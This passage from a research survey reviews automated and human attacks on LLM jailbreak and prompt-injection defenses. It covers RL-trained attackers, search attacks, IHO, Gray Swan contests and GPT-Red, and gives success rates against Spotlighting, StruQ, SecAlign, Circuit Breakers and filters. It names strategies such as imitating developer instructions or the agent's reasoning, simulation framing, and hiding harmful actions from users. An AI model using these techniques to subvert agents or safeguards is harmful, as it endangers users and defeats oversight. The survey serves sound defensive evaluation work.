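Here the attacker is a language model, and training changes its weights. Nasr and colleagues started with a proprietary model that had no safety training. Each session has five rounds. In each round, the model writes a candidate and receives the defended system's reply and a score, which it uses to write the next candidate. The session's result is the best of the five scores. They ran 32 sessions for each sample, then adjusted the weights to make the attacker more likely to write text like the candidates that scored well.

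That makes 160 queries each time the attacker works through a sample. The total number of queries depends on how often it does so during training. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, which presents a rival attack, criticizes Nasr and colleagues for giving no exact figures.

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same task with one another. If $K$ attempts receive rewards $R_1,\dots,R_K$, the advantage of attempt $i$, as *Learning to Inject* (2026) writes it, is

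$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}.$$

Suppose four attempts receive rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The fourth gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training pushes the attacker toward texts like the fourth. If all four receive 0, the attacker learns nothing from them because none did better than the others.

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call this the cold-start problem. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the chance that a group of $K$ attempts contains both a success and a failure is

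$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K.$$

With groups of 32 attempts and a 1% chance of success per attempt, about 27% of the groups are informative. At a 0.01% chance, the share drops to 0.3%. More training does not improve an attacker that never succeeds.

Yin and colleagues saw this happen with two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. They used AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection test cases, and allowed ten attempts at each case. Two established reinforcement-learning attacks, RL-Hammer and PISmith, succeeded in 0% of cases on both models. Yin and colleagues then trained the same small attacker (4 billion parameters) first against an easier model, GPT-5-nano, then against Luna, and finally against Terra. It succeeded in 93.8% of cases on Luna and 45.0% on Terra.

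When Yin and colleagues trained the attacker first against GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano, it later succeeded in only 1.4% of cases on Luna, compared with 87.5% after GPT-5-nano. They recommend quickly testing the frozen attacker on the next model before each stage and continuing only if it succeeds at least occasionally. The same check would help anyone who reports that a reinforcement-learning attack failed against a defense, because a final success rate of zero is little evidence of robustness if the attacker had no successes at the start.

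Other researchers have tried to make the rewards more informative. RL-Hammer, by Wen and colleagues (2025), trains against an undefended model and a defended one at the same time, so that some attempts succeed. *PISmith* (2026) reports that this takes more compute and still works poorly on difficult benchmarks. PISmith instead puts more weight on the rare successes, which doesn't help when there are none. The attacker in *Learning to Inject* also gets credit for beating the best suffix found so far. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains both the attacker and the defender, using several graded signals for both.

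Nasr and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by using token probabilities, which rise before an attack works. They wrote a separate scoring function for each defense. For the jailbreak defenses, they combined the probability of a target reply with a classifier's verdict. For Data Sentinel, they added a term for the secret key, weighted 1.5 times as heavily as the target. Even so, the attacker's scores against Data Sentinel stayed low until about halfway through training, when it found a few partial successes and quickly refined them. A tester who had stopped earlier would have reported that the defense held. Against the other defenses, the scores rose more evenly.

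*PIPETTE* (2026) describes how GRPO training can settle on a narrow, repetitive set of texts because it keeps rewarding whatever worked first. This matters little if the tester only wants to know whether a defense can fail, but it matters to a developer who wants varied attacks for retraining a model. An attacker may also learn to raise its score without achieving the goal, which is a reason to check its successes by hand.

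This effort produces an attacker that the tester can reuse. Yin and colleagues' attacker, trained up to Terra, succeeded within ten attempts in 47.3% of the cases on GPT-6-Luna, a model that was not used in its training.

### Search

A search attack improves its text without changing any model's weights. In 2024, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion showed in a paper on "simple adaptive attacks" that attackers could get past a model's safety training without gradients. Their method relied on prompts that people designed by hand for each target. Nasr and colleagues use a language model to do much of that work.

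Their search has three parts. A controller stores past attempts and selects which ones to build on. A mutator, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at its longest reasoning setting, reads the selected attempts and their results and writes eight new candidates at a time. A scorer runs each candidate against the defended system and returns the result. The limit of 800 queries per scenario allows about 100 rounds.

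To keep the search from getting stuck on one idea, the controller uses an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which sorts the candidates into a grid by length and by how different they are from the others, and keeps only the best candidate in each cell. A short, plain text therefore doesn't compete with a long, elaborate one, and both survive as starting points. The controller also maintains several separate pools and passes the mutator some randomly chosen attempts along with the best ones.

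The simplest scorer would return yes or no. Nasr and colleagues found that this gives the search no way to measure progress, so it becomes little better than random guessing. If one candidate in a thousand works, random guessing would find nothing in 800 queries about 45% of the time. An agent might ignore the planted text completely in one failed attempt and, in another, begin the attacker's task but stop to ask the user for confirmation. A yes-or-no scorer gives both attempts a zero, although the second is the better one to work on.

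Nasr and colleagues didn't find token probabilities useful here. Instead, they showed the mutator the agent's output and had another model, the critic, grade each attempt from 1 to 10. The critic doesn't need to be very accurate, since it only has to rank failed attempts well enough to guide the mutator. A separate check determines whether the attack succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with a simpler algorithm that keeps all candidates in one pool. MAP-Elites did better in a few settings, but they doubt that the choice makes much difference. The attack's strength probably comes from the mutator and the feedback it receives. The mutator used disguises, unusual formats, other languages and encoded text, and at a glance they saw no completely new strategy.

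The method needs only black-box access, and testers can use it against almost any defense without rebuilding the method. But it starts from scratch in every scenario, and each query to the target also requires work by the mutator and the critic. Nasr and colleagues made one run per scenario. They expect that several independent runs would have found more, because results vary and many runs stopped improving long before they had used all 800 queries. A failed search may therefore be due to chance.

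### One standard attack for every defense?

Testers who choose, tune and score their own attacks can do it badly, especially when they are testing their own defense. Image researchers partly address this with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020. It needs no tuning, and anyone can run it and get comparable results. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* credits such attacks with largely solving the reliability problem for image classifiers, though the Sabre team still published a faulty evaluation in 2024. Jailbreak researchers have no standard set of attacks equivalent to AutoAttack.

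Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, so they would expect a standard attack to miss some weaknesses. They identified six recurring ideas in their own attacks on the thirteen image defenses, such as targeting the one component that matters or replacing a loss that doesn't track the attack's success. No idea applied to more than seven of the defenses. An automatic attack would have needed to work out which idea fitted which defense, and in their experience a person had to read the paper and the code to do that.

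Some evidence from language models supports tailoring attacks to each defense. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) tested eight defenses and defeated each with an attack designed for it. Nasr and colleagues used the same search loop against every defense but wrote the scoring functions by hand. Their search against MELON is evidence against the need for tailoring, since it usually succeeded even before they gave it any information about the defense.

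*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* tries to avoid the objection by distinguishing *adaptive* attacks from *adapting* ones. People design an adaptive attack for a particular defense. An adapting attack adjusts itself using the target's responses, and the same code runs against any defense. The paper's own attack, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), is adapting. Its designers consider truly adaptive attacks impractical at scale because each new target takes so much human work.

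IHO is another version of the four-step loop:

1. Propose: an attacker model writes many short prompts, each 32 tokens long, for every harmful behavior in the test. The attacker is a masked diffusion model, which fills in blanks in a text instead of writing from left to right.
2. Score: the target replies, and a judge model rates the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 1.
3. Select: for each behavior, IHO takes roughly the best and worst 3% of the prompts and matches them in pairs, discarding any "best" prompt that scored below 0.35.
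4. Update: training makes the attacker more likely to write the better prompt in each pair. IHO then samples again from the improved attacker, for six cycles in all.

The update uses direct preference optimization. Let $r(p)$ be the log-probability of a prompt $p$ under the attacker in training minus its log-probability under a frozen copy of the original, so that $r(p)$ grows as training makes the prompt likelier. If $p^+$ is the better prompt in a pair and $p^-$ the worse one, training minimizes the average over all pairs of

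$$\log\big(1+e^{-\beta\,(r(p^+)-r(p^-))}\big),$$

where $\beta$ controls how far the attacker may drift from the original. IHO can reuse every scored pair many times, so it needs fewer queries than a method that samples from the target at each training step. It never uses the target's weights or probabilities.

IHO's designers compared it with earlier attacks, allowing each attack 512 replies from the target per behavior. The table shows the percentage of 60 behaviors for which the judge scored at least one reply above 0.8. PAIR uses an unmodified language model to write and revise the prompts, and Jailbreak-R1 is an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth column shows results for the diffusion method that IHO builds on, before any training. GCG can't run against the system with a separate detector.

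| Target | GCG | PAIR | Jailbreak-R1 | Diffusion, untrained | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no defense | 85% | 83% | 92% | 68% | 87% |
| Llama-3-8B, no defense | 53% | 33% | 72% | 58% | 73% |
| Llama-3-8B, Circuit Breakers | 0% | 5% | 13% | 32% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B, Circuit Breakers and detector | – | 7% | 7% | 13% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B, latent adversarial training | 10% | 5% | 22% | 17% | 55% |

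IHO has a large advantage on defended models but little or none on undefended ones. A paper that tested Circuit Breakers, a retraining defense, only with GCG would have reported an ASR of zero. The trained attacker also did about as well on 40 behaviors it hadn't seen in training, although those were probably a little easier.

The budget of 512 replies covers only the final stage of each attack. It excludes IHO's training, which with the listed settings draws 15,360 samples in each of six cycles, or about 1,500 queries per behavior in total. The IHO paper acknowledges in an appendix that training takes a significant number of samples. The budget also excludes GCG's optimization steps, so the comparison isn't tilted toward IHO in that respect.

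The main concern with a standard attack is how much it misses. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack, which used a scoring function written for the purpose, broke Circuit Breakers on every behavior they tried, while IHO reached 62%. The gap may come from measurement, since the two teams used different behaviors and judges, and IHO also reaches 100% if the threshold is 0.5 instead of 0.8. But if some of the gap is real, a defender who ran only IHO would overstate the defense's robustness, as earlier defenders did with GCG.

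The IHO paper also tests whether an attacker trained on one model works against others, which would make testing much less work. This worked between models of similar robustness. Attackers trained on weak models mostly failed against strong ones, and attackers trained on strong models did worse than expected against weak ones. However, against the commercial service GLM-5.3-Flash, an attacker trained on an open Qwen model succeeded on 92.5% of behaviors within 128 attempts, compared with 85% for one trained on the service itself and 22.5% for Jailbreak-R1. The paper suggests that the easier model gave the attacker more early successes to learn from, the same effect that Yin and colleagues exploit with injections. So even a standard attack may need someone to choose a good sequence of practice targets.

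An adaptive attack is also limited by what it can observe. If a filter replaces harmful output with a fixed refusal, IHO receives the same low score whether the base model refused or the filter blocked the output, so the score doesn't show which one to target. Someone who has read the defense's design can tell which one to target, as Choudhary and colleagues showed with Data Sentinel. IHO was also tested only on jailbreaks, so its results provide no evidence about prompt injections, where a successful attack must make an agent take a specific action.

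AI agents might also automate the reading and thinking. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) asked agents to break 75 defenses for image classifiers. The strongest agent broke 18 of 24 exercise-style defenses but only 9 of 51 taken from real research code, and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51. Those models are now old. *Claudini* used much more capable agents and argues that every defense paper should, at a minimum, test against such an agent. Its results only partly support this. The algorithms that beat Meta SecAlign came from work on unrelated models, so they look more like a good general attack than a tailored one. The agents did work directly on GPT-OSS-Safeguard, but the researchers had already chosen which output to force, with that model's format in mind. Tramèr and colleagues consider choosing the right objective a large part of adapting an attack.

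Tramèr and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong as a prediction about language models, where automated attacks have broken defenses without any information about how those defenses work. It remains sound advice for anyone claiming robustness. A shared attack such as IHO would be useful as a first test, since defenses that fail it need no further study and papers that use it can be compared. Passing would be much less informative than failing, and even less so once developers begin to prepare for the test. Nasr and colleagues ask defenders not to treat their attacks as a target, and the request applies even more to a public attack with a fixed procedure. A developer could retrain a model on IHO's prompts until they stopped working without making the model any harder to break in other ways.

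## What human attackers find

For their fourth kind of attack, Nasr and colleagues ran a contest for human attackers. It offered $20,000 in prizes and drew more than 500 participants to 40 challenges built on AgentDojo. For each defense, the organizers picked one pairing of a user's task with an attacker's task and used it as a challenge both with and without the defense, on several base models.

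A participant typed the text to be planted, submitted it, and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. A program then checked whether the attack had succeeded. Success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens the participant had used. The shortest working text for each challenge won $200, so people had a reason to keep experimenting after their first success. The program was sometimes wrong, and human judges ruled on appeals. By the end, participants had beaten every challenge.

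### People against the search attack

In 29 scenarios, people and the automated search faced the same tasks, defenses and base models. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them within its limit of 800 queries per scenario. The crowd also needed fewer queries, and the best participant needed as few as 50, though a person may think for several minutes before each query.

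The comparison is uneven, mostly in the crowd's favor. It counts a scenario as broken if anyone broke it, and as many as several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search had one run. If $n$ people each have an independent chance $p$ of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 300 people each have an independent 1% chance of breaking a defense, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%, even though nearly all of them will fail.

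Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the search broke 69%, more than the other two participants. The gap between 75% and 69% is about two scenarios, and a second run of the search might have closed it. People also spent more effort on some scenarios than on others. Nasr and colleagues say the result would be more reliable if everyone had made the same number of attempts at each.

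The search had some advantages over the human participants. It had more information about the filters, and participants faced a stricter rule for success, because the agent had to complete the user's task as well as the attacker's. Nasr and colleagues dropped the requirement about the user's task when they reported the results, to match how they had scored the automated attacks, but participants had been working toward the harder goal. Under the contest's original rule, the share of successful submissions rounds to 0.0% in a few challenges, so some human successes were either very rare or counted only under the looser rule.

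The contest is therefore good evidence that all 29 scenarios could be broken and that a single run of the search missed about nine of them, but much weaker evidence that a skilled person beats a program given the same effort.

### Conversations instead of single prompts

An earlier study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), found a much larger gap for jailbreaks. It tested four defenses built on Llama-3-8B against 240 harmful behaviors from HarmBench. The attackers were experienced testers at Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing. Each had up to 30 minutes per behavior and unlimited turns with the model, but saw only its replies. If the first tester succeeded only partly, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. A jailbreak counted only if the tester, a reviewer and finally GPT-4o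 all judged it successful.

Li and colleagues compared human attackers with six automated attacks, counting the automated attacks as successful on a behavior if any of the six worked. On the three defenses where they ran both, people's attack success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher. On the fourth, a commercial model called Cygnet, people succeeded on 70.4% of behaviors, whereas its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks. Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better than Circuit Breakers did, but people broke it more often, so a ranking of defenses by automated attacks may not hold for human attackers.

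Li and colleagues' study doesn't show that the human attackers did better because they were human, since the automated attacks had to succeed in a single prompt. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn, and nobody tested people limited to one. The automated attacks also ran with their default settings and weren't adapted to the defenses. Better single-prompt attacks, including Nasr and colleagues' attack on Circuit Breakers, have since closed much of the gap. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two kinds of attack.

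### Public competitions for agents

Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, runs large public contests in which anyone can attack agents for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on one held in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on another from late 2025, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. In both contests, participants could not see the models' names.

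| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Base models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Goal | make the agent break its policy | make the agent do harm and hide it from the user |

In the first contest, each agent had a policy to follow. One was a shopping assistant with information that its user was 14, too young to buy a gun legally. Attackers could argue with the agent directly or plant text in material it would read. An AI judge gave the first verdict, and experts from the British and American government AI institutes could review appeals. Attackers got every model to break its policy in every scenario. Planted text worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct argument.

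Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and reran them on 19 models. Most of the models, including two that had not been in the contest, broke their policy in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attacks.

The second contest used only planted text and also required participants to hide the harmful action from the user, on the reasoning that users mostly read an agent's final reply and not the record of its actions. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model graded whether the final reply revealed it. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action to trigger. An attacker would rarely know this much about a stranger's assistant, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

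Participants broke every model, from Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios to Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For each model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. The growth did not level off, as it would have if participants had been running out of ideas, so a longer contest would probably have found more attacks.

Gray Swan now repeats the arena with new scenarios and models. It had held five more rounds in 2026 by the time the AI developer Reflection published its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

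### What people contribute

Human attackers can reuse an idea across problems. In the arena, a single participant wrote all 63 attacks in a family that presented the agent's situation as a simulation with its own control panel. With only small changes in wording, the attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three other families that spanned several scenarios each came from one person. Nasr and colleagues' search can't reuse discoveries like this, although a trained attacker can.

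Human attackers' ideas are most informative when they come from attacks on the strongest models. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 collected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and reran them on the other models, where success rates were between 44% and 81%. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. A tester may therefore learn more from a few people who can break a robust model than from thousands of successful attacks on weak ones.

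Gray Swan also uses what people write in its contests to train Shade, an automated attacker that it sells, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. CAISI, the American government institute that helped analyze the arena, writes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that contests show what dedicated attackers can still find when a model already resists the known static attacks.

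### What limits human testing

Both Gray Swan contests paid less than $5 in prize money per successful attack. That figure excludes the cost of running the models and judging the results, as well as most of the participants' time. Forbes describes a security engineer who started out breaking models for fun, entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year, and earned $10,000, or about $10 per challenge. A team that hires experts has to pay for every hour. Under Li and colleagues' rules, one attempt at each of the 240 behaviors could take up to 120 hours for a single defense.

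Skilled testers are harder to get than extra testing time. Li and colleagues also had their testers try to recover dangerous biological knowledge from a model that had been trained to forget it. The testers had no technical background in the subject and struggled to succeed within half an hour, so Li and colleagues removed the time limit and ended the testing after 240 hours in total. The testers still succeeded more often than the automated attacks on this task, but less often than they did on HarmBench. In open contests, a small number of skilled participants account for a large share of the successes, so the outcome depends partly on who signs up.

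Human tests are also hard to repeat. Participants learn as a contest goes on, and Zou and colleagues warn that OpenAI's o3 may have looked weaker than it was because it was added late. Rerunning the collected attacks can't replace a new contest. In the arena, many attacks failed when the organizers tried them again on the same model they had worked against. Results on newer models are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack in the 2025 arena's dataset, but this doesn't show how well the same people would do if they attacked it directly.

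Nasr and colleagues advise researchers who can't afford a contest to spend some time attacking their own defense by hand, because its designers are often in the best position to find its weaknesses. They also recommend releasing the code with an easy way for others to try attacking the defense.

### Whether automated attackers have caught up

The main evidence comes from *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI published in July 2026. The paper describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against a varied group of models that were learning to resist it at the same time. GPT-Red can try a draft attack on the defender, read a record of what the defender did, and revise the attack before submitting it. The researchers tested it against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from the 2025 arena, none of which it had trained on. It succeeded in 84% of them, compared with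 13% for people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

The 13% calls for as much caution as Nasr and colleagues' 100%. Wallace and colleagues compare average success rates, so a scenario that only a few people broke adds little to the human score. They also report that an ordinary GPT-5.5, asked for a single attack and given no access to the target, did about as well as the people. That would be surprising if 13% represented people's best work against GPT-5.1 after many tries. It is more likely an average over stored attacks, including ones written for other models. People also had less time with GPT-5.1, which joined only for the second of the arena's two main waves. GPT-Red probably beats the typical contest entry by a wide margin, but nobody has compared it with a motivated crowd under Nasr and colleagues' rule.

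Wallace and colleagues note that the result doesn't mean that GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may find kinds of attack that it doesn't. OpenAI's researchers told MIT Technology Review (*Meet GPT-Red*, 2026) that it had found a type of attack they had not seen before, in which planted text imitates the target's own reasoning. But Zou and colleagues had already listed essentially the same technique among the most common successful strategies in their spring 2025 contest. In the arena later that year, the technique had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified.

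GPT-Red seems to be strongest at refining such an idea. In the arena, 4.3% of the attempts that used this technique succeeded. In OpenAI's hard tests of the same technique in chat, 94.8% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded. The settings differ too much for an exact comparison, but the higher rate fits a comment by one of GPT-Red's creators, who told MIT Technology Review that it is extremely persistent once it has found an attack.

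Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has practiced less on images, multi-turn attacks, and jailbreaks. Li and colleagues found that humans had a large advantage in multi-turn jailbreaks, so the best evidence for automated attackers gives little information about the area where people had done best.

Attacks can also lack variety. In OpenAI's early experiments, an attacker trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow set of strategies, so the researchers added more defenders. *AutoPI* (2026) instead works through a fixed catalogue of injection techniques and measures how much of the catalogue it covers.

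Few testers could repeat OpenAI's work, because training GPT-Red took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent commercial models, and OpenAI keeps the attacker private. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) presents PIMiner, a search-based alternative meant to narrow the gap with trained attackers, and tests it on the arena's scenarios.

AI developers still pay for human attacks. OpenAI is one of the arena's partners, and Reflection and other developers are sponsoring a three-week public bounty in which people attack complete commercial agents instead of simulated ones.

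## Results against defenses based on prompts, training and filters

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses. Two of them, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on hidden checks. The other ten add instructions, retrain the base model, or filter inputs and outputs. Developers can add six of these ten to almost any model: two that add instructions and all four filters. Nasr and colleagues used the same search attack on these six in AgentDojo, so the results are comparable.

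The six add-on defenses in the table run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the table also gives a second adaptive result for OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 Mini. The ready-made attack is a single template that comes with AgentDojo, and utility is the share of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks that the agent completed. Meta SecAlign faced the same attacks without a separate base model, because it is a retrained version of Llama-3.3-70B.

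The remaining three defenses required different tests. RPO and Circuit Breakers faced HarmBench's harmful requests, and StruQ faced attackers who tried to make the model print a fixed phrase. The 0% for Circuit Breakers is the generic GCG attack's success rate in the IHO study, and the 4% for StruQ is the GCG success rate its designers reported.

| Defense | Ready-made or generic attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Utility |
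|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| RPO | – | 98% | – | – |
| Circuit Breakers | 0% | 100% | – | – |
| StruQ | 4% | 100% | – | – |
| Meta SecAlign | 5% | 96% | – | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |

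The ready-made template is a weak test, since it succeeded in only 30% of scenarios on Gemini with no defense. Spotlighting lowered that rate by two percentage points. Nasr and colleagues mention success rates as low as 1% for ready-made attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but the 1% comes from running Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, where the rate was already 5% without Spotlighting.

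### Added instructions

Spotlighting adds special markers to the input so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Both assume that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task, and try to keep the model focused on that task.

On Gemini, neither Spotlighting nor Prompt Sandwiching made much difference to the search attack. People in the contest also produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. One common technique presents the attacker's task as something the agent must do before it can do what the user asked. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because an agent focused on that request has a reason to carry out the attacker's step.

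RPO (robust prompt optimization) defends against jailbreaks with a piece of text that the developer adds to every prompt to make the model refuse harmful requests. A program uses gradients to search for this text, much as an attacker uses GCG to search for a suffix, and optimizes it against a collection of earlier attacks and new ones from automated attackers. The defense therefore relies on the text also blocking other attacks. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of HarmBench behaviors, and GCG, run against the defended model, succeeded on 96%.

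Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked against these three defenses and the kinds that worked without them. If a defense had blocked some kinds of attack, the successful ones should have been different.

Earlier papers had already found that early injection defenses were weak. In March 2024, *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used gradients to write one planted text meant to work whatever the user had asked for. The text was optimized on only five examples, and it succeeded against a Llama 2 model about half the time on average across seven kinds of task. It also remained effective against several defenses that previous papers had reported as working. A year later, seven months before Nasr and colleagues, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt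 Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* found that eight defenses for agents were also weak.

### Retraining

StruQ and the related SecAlign train a model to keep the developer's instruction separate from the data it should process. Special delimiter tokens mark where each part begins. The training examples include documents with planted instructions, and the model learns to ignore them. The system also removes the delimiters from incoming data so that an attacker can't insert them.

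The designers reported that handwritten injections almost never worked against StruQ or SecAlign, and that GCG succeeded about 4% of the time against StruQ and never against SecAlign. But these figures came mainly from testing whether an attack could make the model print one fixed phrase.

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, downloaded the StruQ and SecAlign models, both retrained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and gave the attacker many different tasks. They scored each attack from 0 to 1 by how well the model did the attacker's task. Ordinary GCG scored 0.80 and 0.88 against StruQ on two benchmarks, and 0.24 and 0.72 against SecAlign. These figures are rough because GCG is slow, so they ran it on only 50 cases from one benchmark and 25 from the other.

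Because the system removes the real delimiters, the adapted attack uses the ordinary tokens whose internal representations are closest to them. This raised GCG's score to 1.00 on both benchmarks against StruQ, and to 0.46 and 0.88 against SecAlign. Most of the damage to StruQ therefore came from giving the attacker more varied goals, before the attack was adapted. If a defense was tuned and tested on one narrow goal, a fair test needs varied goals as well as an adapted attack.

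Jia and colleagues also found a loss of utility that the StruQ and SecAlign papers had missed. Those papers compared the retrained and original models with an older OpenAI model and found that both gave better answers than the older model at about the same rate. This comparison can hide a loss, because two models of different quality may both beat a weak one. When Jia and colleagues compared the models directly, a judge model preferred StruQ's answers to the original Llama's only 21.6% of the time, and SecAlign's 36.4% of the time. On a set of ordinary language tasks, the average score fell from 0.65 for the original to 0.54 for StruQ and 0.48 for SecAlign.

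Nasr and colleagues kept the attack goal from StruQ's original evaluation, which was to make the model print a fixed phrase, and their reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case they tried. Most of the successful texts imitated instructions from the system's developer. StruQ relies on the model to treat anything in the data section as data, however official it looks, and the training hadn't made the model do so reliably. Chawin Sitawarin, one of StruQ's designers, is a coauthor of the study by Nasr and colleagues.

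Meta SecAlign applies similar training to a much larger model. Its designers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's ready-made attacks. Nasr and colleagues measured 5%, compared with 35% for the original Llama, so the training clearly helped against ready-made attacks. But the search still succeeded in 96% of scenarios, and its successful attacks took a median of 37 queries, compared with 14 for the original Llama. Making an attacker use about two and a half times as many queries is far less protection than a 2% success rate suggests.

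OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini with Instruction Hierarchy, a method that teaches a model to rank instructions by source, so that the developer's instructions override text returned by a tool. Jia and colleagues attacked this model with an old handwritten injection that combines several simple tricks. The injection scored 0.68 and 0.75 on their two benchmarks without any adaptation.

Circuit Breakers is a training method that defends against jailbreaks by changing a model's representations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text. It redirects the representations that accompany harmful output, so that the model can't continue a harmful reply even after starting one.

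*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) compares the internal representations of Llama-3-8B with and without circuit-breaker training when the model is given a prewritten opening of a harmful reply. From the tenth layer on, the representations diverged sharply while the models were still reading the opening. For another prompt, they diverged only after the model had begun to write. The mechanism therefore works as intended when it is triggered. According to the paper, the composition of the training data influences which harmful inputs trigger it, and an attacker can look for inputs that don't.

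Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack found successful inputs for every HarmBench behavior they tried. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, report a similar result by Schwinn and Geisler, who broke both released Circuit Breakers models in 100% of cases. Schwinn and Geisler made only three changes to an attack that the defense's designers had already run. The attack changes the numbers that represent the input, not its words, so it needs the model's weights and wouldn't work through a chat window. But the result shows that the designers had chosen a strong kind of attack and carried it out badly, as had happened in tests of several image defenses.

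### Why training on fixed attacks does not generalize

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign all rely on collections of attacks that their designers wrote or generated for training. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $x_i$ a training input, $a_i$ the attack that goes with it, and $\ell$ a loss that is high when the attack works. Training on a fixed collection means choosing the weights that solve

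$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta;\,x_i,a_i).$$

The attacks $a_i$ stay fixed during training, so the weights only have to handle those attacks. In most machine learning, a partly overfitted model is still useful because new cases resemble the training cases, but an attacker deliberately looks for cases that don't.

Adversarial training, the method that held up for image classifiers, instead solves

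$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{a\in A}\ \ell(\theta;\,x_i,a).$$

Here $A$ is the set of permitted attacks. At every stage of training, the developer searches $A$ for the attack that works best on the current model. Whenever the model learns to resist one attack, the search finds another, so the model can't succeed by memorizing a list of attacks.

A simple calculation shows how a model can do well on a fixed test while a search still beats it. Suppose that training cuts the chance that a single attack text works from 5% to 0.5%. A test with one text per scenario would report a tenfold improvement. If an attacker can try 800 texts and each has an independent 0.5% chance, at least one will work with probability

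$$1-(1-0.005)^{800}\approx 98\%.$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and a good search improves as it goes. But Meta SecAlign's results follow the same pattern, with a large drop for a single template and a small drop for the search.

Optimizing attacks inside the training loop protects only against the set $A$ that the search covers, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. For text, $A$ includes anything a person could write, so developers use substitutes for a full search. Latent adversarial training, for example, searches for disturbances to the model's internal states instead of its input text, but the IHO attack still beat it on more than half of the behaviors. Data Sentinel's detector also trained on freshly optimized attacks, but it failed against a kind of text that those attacks had not covered.

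OpenAI's GPT-Red is closer to the image method, because the attacker and the models it attacks learn at the same time. Most academic designers of defenses don't have the computing power for this.

### Filters

A filter is attractive because the developer doesn't have to change the base model. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known jailbreaks or injections to classify text. Google hasn't published how Model Armor works.

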